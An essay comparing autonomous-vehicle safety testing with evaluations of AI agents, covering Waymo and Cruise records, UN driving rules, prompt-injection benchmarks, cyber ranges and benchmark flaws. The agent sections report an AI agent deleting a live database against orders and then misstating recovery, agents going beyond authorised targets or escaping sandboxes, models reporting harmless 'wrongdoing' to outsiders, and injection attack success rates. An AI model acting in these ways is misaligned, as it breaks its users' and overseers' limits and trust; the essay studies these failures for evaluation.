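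### How many miles would be enough?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated the distance for RAND, a US research organisation. Suppose a car has the same small chance *F* of a fatal failure in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is

(1 − *F*)ⁿ ≈ exp(−*nF*)

If the failure rate per mile, *F*, is so high that the chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is below 5%, testers who see a clean record over that distance can rule out that value of *F* with 95% confidence. The limit is the value of *F* at which exp(−*nF*) = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *nF* is about 3, and the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean miles is about 3/*n*.

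US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. If test cars drive *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence limit on their death rate is about 3/*n*. That limit falls to the 2013 rate at about 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

The figure of 275 million miles is the best case because it assumes no deaths. A car as safe as the average driver would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and even a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. To measure the death rate to within 20%, testers need to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

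*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the estimates in the billions of miles use a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. It proposes a method for fleets with ten or fewer fatal crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula.

Injuries are much easier to study. Police reports recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a car matches that rate. Fleets have also grown. Waymo said in March 2026 that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, which adds up to 275 million in about 16 months. But those cars were already carrying passengers, so the evidence came too late to inform the decision to launch. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but Waymo changes its software, so strictly the count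 should restart with every release that affects driving.

### What track runs add

Testers can get further by splitting the crash rate into two factors:

crashes per mile = encounters with a hazard per mile × chance of a crash in each encounter

A car's total collision rate is the sum, over every kind of hazard, of how often the car meets the hazard multiplied by its chance of a collision when it does. A track test measures the second factor, and does so very efficiently for rare hazards. Suppose a child runs out in front of a car once every 100,000 miles. If the car completes 300 varied track runs without a collision, the 3/*n* rule puts its chance of hitting the child at no more than 1% per encounter, or one collision in 10 million miles. Showing the same for this one hazard on the road would take 30 million miles without a collision, and the laboratory can repeat the 300 runs after a software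 update.

But track tests can't measure the first factor, which a robotaxi partly controls. In the trial described earlier, Waymo's car slowed down before the child dummy emerged, so it would meet fewer such emergencies than a car that kept its speed. Testers also can't discover a hazard they didn't think of by doing more runs.

RAND has argued that a road test like the one for new drivers could show that an ADS has basic skills, but not how safely it performs. The short test works fairly well for people because the examiner can assume they know many things it doesn't check. For example, a teenager who can park and turn left almost certainly also knows what a school bus is.

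### A driving test for software

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) at the University of Michigan tried to get both kinds of evidence by combining a licensing-style test with a large amount of simulated traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies both parts to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, mostly in a simulation of Mcity, the university's test track.

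The first part has 14 scenarios, which represent 71.5% of crashes in the kind of city driving the team chose. They graded the cases in each scenario by difficulty. For a car cutting in ahead, for example, they took 11,701 real cut-ins from a driving dataset and calculated how hard the test car would have to brake in each possible version. A case was high-risk if fewer than 1% of the human drivers had braked that hard. They left out cases that required harder braking than any human driver in the data had done.

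The team ran each case three times. To pass a case, Autoware had to avoid a collision in all three runs, and to pass a scenario, it had to pass every case. It passed 499 of the 723 cases and 6 of the 14 scenarios. It stopped for pedestrians at a crosswalk in all 50 cases, but hit pedestrians crossing elsewhere in 26 of 33. In one of the easier cases, the pedestrian was 14.7 m away, and the car braked late and never harder than 2.5 m/s², less than a third of what a dry test track allows. Autoware also crashed in all 51 cases in which an oncoming car drifted into its lane.

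In the second part, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of the simulated town among other traffic. Crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that most laps would have been uninformative, so the team made the surrounding drivers perform dangerous manoeuvres more often, then corrected for this when calculating the crash rate. If a manoeuvre happens once in 10,000 opportunities on real roads and once in 10 in the simulation, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This technique, called importance sampling, gives an unbiased estimate of the crash rate as long as the real-road frequencies are right.

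The estimate for Autoware was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, or one every 332 miles. That is about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan, who crash about three times per million miles. When the team filled the town with simulated human drivers instead, those drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure. This supports the traffic model, but it can't show that the simulated drivers react realistically to a car that behaves as oddly as Autoware did.

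The laps also revealed a fault that a fixed list of tests would probably have missed. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position relative to the test car, Autoware hit an error while planning a new path, and the test car stayed where it was. The team reported the fault and the developers fixed it.

Autoware is research software, and Liu and colleagues say it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so its crash rate is weak evidence of how safe robotaxis in service are. The work on the physical track was also only a demonstration. A Tesla with the company's Full Self-Driving software, which needs a supervising driver, passed all ten cases with a dummy car and a dummy child, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

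Pairing fixed scenarios with simulated traffic still seems right to me. The fixed scenarios are easy to understand, and a system that fails them should not be on the road. The simulated traffic gives an estimate of how often the system would crash and reveals combinations of events that no one scripted.

### Waymo's evidence

Waymo combines the same ingredients with a large fleet on public roads, which the Michigan team didn't have. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) presents the company's early road record alongside reconstructions of fatal crashes and collision-avoidance tests. In the collision-avoidance tests, Waymo recreated the moments before real crashes and compared its system with a model of a sober driver who never looks away from the hazard. It reported in 2022 that the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and its own system avoided 75%. The model driver is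 harder to beat than an average driver, but Waymo designed the model, chose the crashes and ran the tests.

The company now publishes a running comparison with human drivers. Up to June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
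| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

All the rows count crashes regardless of fault. In the first row, Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance matters with so few crashes, but assuming the benchmark is exact, the true reduction is very likely at least 85%, even if Waymo was lucky.

The total distance is almost the same as RAND's 275 million miles, but at least two fatal crashes have involved Waymo cars. Other drivers triggered both, but they count in a comparison that ignores fault. With two events, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 6.3/*n* instead of 3/*n*, or 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That is about twice the death rate RAND used as its benchmark, so the record so far can't show whether Waymo's cars are less likely than human drivers to be in a fatal crash.

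Raw crash counts can also mislead by making a growing fleet look less safe. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

Most of the criticism concerns the human crash rates used as benchmarks. The benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's own rates vary much less, from 0.52 to 0.86. Waymo adjusts the benchmarks for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises them to account for injury crashes not reported to the police. Both adjustments are sensible, but the second relies on a national estimate that may not fit every city.

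The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The title of Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) sums up one objection to this benchmark. Comparison with the average driver is a reasonable way to judge whether robotaxis reduce harm when they replace ordinary driving, but a poor way to judge whether a particular robotaxi drives as well as it should.

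Analysts have also raised the concern that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The results therefore don't carry over to country roads or to another company's cars.

The best outside check so far comes from IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Researchers reviewed the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

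The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Some of this variation may reflect differences in what drivers and police record in each city. The researchers also had to judge every crash, and stricter or looser judgements would change the totals. I still find the overall conclusion convincing, because two analyses, done with different methods by people with different interests, agree closely on injuries.

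### Failures outside the scenarios

Good averages can hide a dangerous fault, as happened at Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

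Pulling over is often right after a fault or a minor collision, and the 2018 framework for NHTSA lists it as an option. It was disastrous here because the car's software had not located the pedestrian. An ordinary braking test could not have revealed the problem. Euro NCAP's child test, for example, ends when the car stops or hits the dummy, and the dragging happened after that point.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they respond after a collision. Cruise also paid a penalty to NHTSA for omitting the dragging from its crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

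Waymo's cars have broken an ordinary traffic rule about school buses. When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing, drivers must stop and wait, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 times that Waymo cars drove past its stopped buses. Waymo changed the software, but the district reported more violations after the first fixes. In December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, both opened inquiries.

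A laboratory could easily stage a stopped school bus with flashing lights. It is harder to know that a car that has driven millions of miles still needs the test, and how many versions of the scene to try. The violations hurt no one, so they didn't appear in Waymo's crash comparison either. The school district found them because its buses carry cameras.

A crash in Santa Monica more closely resembles a track test. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (The Verge Today, 2026) reports that a child near a school ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, in front of a Waymo car going about 17 mph. The car braked and, by the company's account, hit the child at about 6 mph. The child reported minor injuries. A car at 6 mph has about an eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 17 mph. Euro NCAP gives partial credit for slowing down that much, while any contact is a failure under the US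 braking standard. Neither scoring rule shows whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly past the school.

### What the UN rules require

Regulators have responded by asking manufacturers to argue that the whole system is safe, with track results as part of the evidence. On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is also open to countries that use self-certification, such as the United States.

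Under both, an ADS must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists what a manufacturer must do. The manufacturer needs a safety management system that auditors can inspect, with procedures for finding and controlling risks from the first design to the last car in service. It must show that its simulations, track tests and road trials are credible, and submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. Its cars must record safety-relevant data, and after launch it must monitor them and report serious occurrences to the authorities.

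Suppose a manufacturer claims that its robotaxi handles children who run out from behind parked vehicles at least as well as a careful driver. It might support the claim with 100,000 simulated encounters, 200 track runs that match the simulation, and road data showing how the car slows down beside parked vehicles. The track runs matter mainly because they show whether the simulation can be trusted. For the same reason, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a June 2026 amendment, requires manufacturers to document what each simulation tool covers and where its limits are.

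The authority can then run confirmatory tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the wording, explains that the authority chooses scenarios based on what the system does, where it is meant to operate and the claims in the safety case. The engineering body SAE proposed going further in its own *ADS* (2026), by letting an authority point to situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for more tests. This resembles Euro NCAP's spot checks, but without an agreed grid of cases or a formula for penalizing a failed check.

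### Why there are few fixed pass marks

Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, explained in March 2026 that the drafters deliberately based the rules more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

There are good reasons not to prescribe a fixed list of test scenarios. The same rules have to cover a motorway lorry and a city shuttle, which face few of the same situations. A fixed list would also go out of date, and manufacturers would tune their systems to it, as some did with crash tests. Experience with the US braking standard suggests that an exact test can take a decade to agree and enforce. AAMVA (2026), the association of state licensing officials in North America, also favoured performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones in its comments on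 the draft.

The main drawback is that an authority will find it much harder to reject a safety case than to fail a car on a test. A test shows whether the car hits the dummy, but an authority that doubts a long technical argument has to find the flaw in it, often when the manufacturer has more engineers and all the data. The manufacturer also decides which claims to make. If it never thinks about a pedestrian trapped under the car, its safety case won't cover that, and an overworked assessor may not notice the omission.

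It is also unclear how a manufacturer should prove that its system matches a competent and careful driver. Under proposed wording in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply the idea, and no method would count as better than the others. One company could use a model of an attentive driver and another crash statistics, and the same system might pass by one method and fail by the other. Countries that apply UN type-approval rules generally accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer would have reason to seek approval where the assessors are most lenient.

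Much of this depends on guidance that wasn't ready when the rules passed. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) was still a draft, due for discussion that September. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but calls them a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

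I think the drafters were right not to rely on a fixed list, but an authority could still require a short one as a minimum, perhaps like the Michigan test. Autoware would have failed that test at once, without anyone having to read a safety case.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets out the European Union's type-approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The European Commission (2025) later added guidance on how to describe the operational design domain and on the tests that the approval authority has to conduct in addition to reviewing paperwork.

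### The American position

The United States supported the UN work, but that doesn't make the rules American law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), once the forum has established a global technical regulation, each participating country is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing. Adoption would be awkward under self-certification, because no authority would read the safety case before launch.

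In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a partial substitute, a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Participating companies would have had independent assessors review their safety cases and safety management systems, and would have given the agency more data about their operations. NHTSA has since withdrawn the proposal, so it now relies mainly on its power to investigate defects and seek recalls, and on the crash reports that companies must file.

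NHTSA has required those reports since 2021, under a standing order that covers automated driving systems and the more advanced kinds of driver assistance. At first, companies had to report even trivial damage, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. An amendment in 2025 raised the threshold. In 2026 NHTSA asked for permission to keep collecting the reports for another three years, with simpler requirements that it says focus on the information most critical to safety.

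The order was designed to find defects, and it is much less useful for measuring safety. IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of redundant records before they could start. They judged that only 22% of 736 relevant crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have reported. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

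The biggest gap in the data is mileage, and it would be easy to fill. Companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes that a driver would probably have reported to the police, but without the mileage it couldn't calculate whether Cruise's cars crashed more or less often than human drivers.

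## What plays the part of the test track for AI agents?

For AI agents, the test track is a sandbox containing simulated customers, files, websites or whole company networks. Testers give the agent a job, let it act, and check what it has changed. These tests are cheaper to repeat than track runs, but testers have less information for designing them, because there is no national record of agent failures and few developers state the conditions in which an agent is meant to work. The tests also go out of date within months.

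### Simulated customers

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts the agent on a phone company's help desk. A language model plays a customer whose mobile data has stopped working. The agent can look up the account and read the company's policy, but only the customer can change settings on the phone, so the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. At the end, a program checks whether the phone works, so nobody has to judge the conversation.

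The phone-company part of the test has 114 tasks. When it came out in June 2025, no model scored above 49% on it. Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 96.7%.

An earlier version, *τ-bench* by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), covered a shop and an airline, where the customer could only talk. It introduced a stricter score that counts a task only if the agent completes it in every one of several attempts. The US braking standard is strict in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed just under half the tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks in all eight attempts.

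The simulated customer is the counterpart of the child dummy, but it is much less repeatable. The language model that generates the customer's messages words the complaint differently each time and sometimes departs from its script, so the simulated customer, rather than the agent, may have caused a failed run. Vehicle testers would discard a run in which the dummy left its path, but agent testers can do the same only if they notice the departure from the script.

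### Instructions planted by an attacker

An agent that reads emails or web pages may come across text that an attacker wrote to look like an instruction. If the agent obeys, the attacker can use its permissions. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues built *AgentDojo* (2024), the standard early test for this weakness, from 97 ordinary office, travel and banking tasks and 629 cases with hostile text planted in the data.

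In January 2025, the US government's AI Safety Institute used AgentDojo to test an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack it tried succeeded in 11% of cases. Specialists then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded in 81%. Repeating attacks also raised their average success rate across a set of tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts.

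Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger trial in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. In a public competition, people tried 1.8 million times to get 22 agents to break their rules in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts worked, or about 3.3%. If each attempt independently had a 3.3% chance of working, an attacker who tried 25 times would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once.

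An attacker can keep changing an attack until an AI agent fails, whereas the pedestrian in a braking test doesn't adapt to the car. Euro NCAP can publish its test grid and still learn something from a pass, but an agent's pass against a published list of attacks shows little about how it would handle the next attack. It would be more useful to report how many attempts a skilled attacker needs to succeed.

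### Scenarios written by another model

Writing test scenarios by hand is slow, so some testers have a language model do it. In an early example, ToolEmu (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a model imitated the agent's tools and made up plausible responses from systems such as a bank or a building's heating controls. Human reviewers judged that about 69% of the failures ToolEmu found could really have happened.

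Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) automates more of the work. A tester describes a situation in a sentence or two. An "auditor" model then generates a fictional company, people and tools, and adapts the scenario as the model under test responds. A third model scores the transcript. Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 starting descriptions.

In some scenarios, the model under test discovered wrongdoing at its fictional employer and could report it to outsiders. Some models reported it even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water in the ocean. These harmless scenarios work like one of Euro NCAP's robustness layers. The auditor kept the setting of a scandal but removed the harm, and the models that still made a report were apparently responding to the setting.

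Because the auditor adapts to each model, no two models face quite the same test, so the method is better for discovering problems than for ranking products. Details of an invented company may also reveal that the scenario is a test, which matters if the model behaves differently when it detects one.

### The Zero Energy network

The closest thing to a full-scale track is a cyber range, a simulated company network where testers check whether an agent can break in. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the hardest range that the institute, a government research body, has built.

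Its predecessor, The Last Ones, simulated a small, weakly defended network with no active defences. An attack on it had 32 steps, which the AI Security Institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second.

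Zero Energy is meant to be more like a well-run company. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as the network of a fictional firm doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path deliberately included for the model to find, so the builders didn't know in advance whether it could be solved.

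Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. The figure for GPT-6 Astra excludes runs that didn't finish, so it could be too high if the model was doing badly in those runs.

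Three features of the test made it easier than a real attack on such a company. No security team was watching the network, so a model could take many hours and make mistakes without anyone cutting it off. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs don't show what someone using the public version could do. Finally, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra more access than the institute had intended.

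Euro NCAP would discard a run that broke its tolerances, but the institute kept its runs and disclosed the error. Disclosing it was much better than saying nothing, but a dozen more runs on a corrected network would show how much the error mattered and would cost about $2,000 in model usage. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so if it had the same extra access, that access alone can't explain why the newer models succeeded.

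The institute says the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. By OpenAI's definition, a model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Zero Energy is good evidence for the second ability, though it is one imitation target with nobody defending it. It is weaker evidence for the first, because a single simulated network can't represent many real systems.

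The difference between models is the result most likely to hold up. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through, and its successors always did. Constantin reports that the newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its ranges before. A tester could measure how much active defenders would help by adding them to the same network and comparing the results.

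### Matching the parts

Most parts of a vehicle test have a counterpart in these agent tests, although some match better than others:

| Vehicle test | Agent test | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle under test | The model with its instructions, tools, permissions, memory and safeguards | A customer can change most of these in minutes |
| Target | A simulated customer, planted text, copied files or an imitation network | It may respond differently in every run |
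| Scenario grid | Tasks varied by wording, tools, permissions and difficulty | Few of these have a natural order, as speed does |
| Impact speed | Steps completed or damage done | Half the steps may cause no harm or most of it |
| Operational design domain | A statement of where and how the agent may work | Usually missing |

Impact speed is one of the looser matches. Its counterpart is partial credit, such as the average of 22 steps out of 32, which shows progress before any model completes the whole task. A lower impact speed always means a less severe collision, but the number of steps completed is not a reliable measure of harm. An attacker who gets 22 steps into a network may have stolen nothing, while an agent that carries out one wrong step in a routine task may have deleted the only copy of a file.

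The US Department of Energy describes a test tool called Stormbreaker that can change one component at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, and measure the effect. It can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. Swiss Re's testers similarly raised a car's speed until it failed, on the fairly safe assumption that a car that fails at one speed won't do better at a higher one.

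With agents, it is risky to assume that failing an easier test means failing the harder ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on cyber challenges against real software and hardware, in four grades of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 14%, 15%, 17% and none, respectively. Some of this may be chance, but what is hard for people is evidently not a reliable guide to what is hard for a model. A tester who stopped at the first failure could miss things the agent can do.

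Testers of AI agents can run many copies at once, which is a large practical advantage. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 test runs took place over four days in November, which was too little time to do them one after another. Testing each of 36 combinations five times, as one might for Euro NCAP's child test, would cost only about $30,000 at the median price of a Zero Energy run. But places to run agents are scarce. The institute needed five months to build one network, whereas a vehicle laboratory can use its one track for thousands of different runs.

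### The model is only part of what is tested

A car arrives at the laboratory with its sensors, software and brakes already fitted together, but someone has to write surrounding software before an AI model can act. This software, often called a harness, passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. Two testers with the same model and the same tasks can get very different scores because their harnesses differ.

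An agent's score on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the set-up used to run it. The test is a set of puzzle games with no instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to its maker's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8% respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat both on the standard set-up, with 81.2%. That is the only set-up on which both Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra have results, and a buyer who compared Claude's standard score with GPT-6.2 Astra's adapted one would get their order on it wrong.

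The two set-ups differ in what the model can carry from one move to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the organisation that runs the test, the standard set-up lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one preserves its reasoning between moves and compresses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

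| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Going from medium to maximum effort adds 24 percentage points on the standard set-up but makes almost no difference on the adapted one. A tester who used only one set-up would misjudge the effect of effort on the other, so changing one component at a time isn't always enough.

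OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, after an older model scored poorly, the company raised its scores just by letting it retain its reasoning and compress its history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's.

OpenAI benefits from the set-up that gives its models higher scores, but those scores can still be accurate. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies because it tests every model in the same way, just as Euro NCAP puts every car's adjustable braking on its middle setting. Testers should use the set-up that customers will have if they want to learn whether a product is safe. If they want to learn whether a model could do something dangerous, they should use the strongest set-up they can build, because an attacker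 can build one too. Readers can't use a score for any of these purposes unless it's published with a description of the harness.

The harness can also change after a test or between tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that the research group substantially upgraded its harness for a well-known coding test in February 2026. Models tested before the upgrade can't be compared fairly with those tested after it unless the group retested the earlier ones.

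### Scenarios without crash records

Najm and colleagues could rank vehicle scenarios because they had police records of crashes. The nearest equivalent for AI is the AI Incident Database, which contains more than a thousand incidents. Volunteers and editors have compiled it since 2020, mostly from news stories. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that finds news reports automatically.

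Many of the incidents in the database don't involve agents, such as faked videos, wrongful arrests after face recognition and crashes of automated cars. News outlets also favour stories that are strange or involve a famous company, so an agent that quietly enters wrong figures in a thousand spreadsheets will probably never appear. A tester therefore can't use the database to work out which failures are most common or do the most harm in total, as vehicle researchers did. The database also doesn't record how often people use agents without trouble, so a tester can't calculate a failure rate from it.

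The record of incidents involving AI agents works better as a source of stories, like the 44 that General Motors once wrote about crashes. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a user's live database, even though the user, Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. It then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be recovered.

A tester could turn this into a logical scenario with four variables: where the ban on changes appears (the user's message or a project file), whether the database is labeled as live, whether a backup exists, and how long ago the agent received the ban (five minutes, an hour or a day). These give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 concrete scenarios. A tester can't tell from news reports which of these variables caused the failure, but could find out in an afternoon by running the scenarios in a sandbox.

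Developers have far better records than the public does, because their systems can log every action an agent takes. After agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI used its own records to design a test based on the incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the test, which measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

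That is a large improvement, and vehicle testers would recommend building a test from a real failure. But the company designed this test for a failure it was trying to fix. An outside tester could check how far the improvement goes by changing the target, the tools and the reason the task is impossible. IIHS did a similar check when it crashed cars on the passenger's side.

Pooling companies' records would help more than collecting news. MITRE, the organisation that runs the carmakers' PARTS partnership, started a scheme in 2024 for companies to share reports of AI security incidents confidentially. A version of PARTS for agents would also need exposure data, such as the number of tasks agents had attempted with each kind of tool. AI developers could count these tasks directly, whereas PARTS had to estimate exposure indirectly. Sharing the records would be harder, because logs contain customers'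 private work and a company has little reason to give its competitors or critics a list of its failures.

### What is an agent's operating domain?

Testers use a robotaxi's operational design domain to decide which conditions to cover. Many AI agents come with a list of prohibited uses but no statement of where they are meant to work, and one customer may use a product to sort photographs while another uses it to manage payroll.

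In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf proposed borrowing the idea from driving. She argued that nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model without first specifying its purpose and where it will run, because a hazard depends on the surrounding system. For example, a wrong answer that is only a nuisance in a quiz game can be dangerous in a clinic.

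*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a different part of the domain, the role left to the human. Its five levels describe the user as an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. An operator directs every step, while an observer can only watch and press an emergency stop. The paper suggests that a third party could issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may work. This would help testers a good deal, since an agent that asks before every payment needs different tests from one that doesn't. But the levels leave out the agent's surroundings, so an agent tidying a test folder and one running a power station are at the same level if the user is an observer in both cases.

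A usable statement would probably combine the two ideas. For a coding agent, it might read like this:

- The agent may edit files in one project and run the project's own tests.
- It may read documentation from a list of approved websites, but not messages from strangers.
- It may not touch live databases, spend money or change its own permissions.
- A person approves every change before it goes live.
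- A session lasts up to eight hours, and no more than five copies work on the project at once.

Each line describes something testers can vary or check. If the agent reads only approved websites, testers can concentrate hostile instructions on those sites. If sessions last eight hours, a ten-minute test isn't enough.

Administrators can also enforce these limits in software in ways that aren't possible on roads. A robotaxi company can't prevent snow, but an administrator can keep an agent out of a live database by withholding the password. Enforcement isn't perfect, since agents have escaped supposedly sealed test environments, but a limit built into permissions is still much more effective than one written in a manual.

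The main objection is that customers buy general-purpose agents because they don't know in advance what they will need, so a narrow domain would remove much of their value. The developer also often doesn't control the final product, since another company may add the tools. It would make sense for the company that grants the permissions to write the statement and for the model's developer to supply test results for common combinations. A customer who then connects the agent to the payroll would at least know that this use was untested.

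### Tests that wear out

Tests for AI agents can become too easy within months, whereas vehicle tests usually take years. Agent tests can also stop measuring what they were meant to measure.

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented example. It contains 500 real bugs and feature requests from public software projects. The agent gets the description and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version and removed those that seemed unfair. Scores on it became a standard part of announcements of new models.

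In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped using the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of its models couldn't solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with any other name failed.

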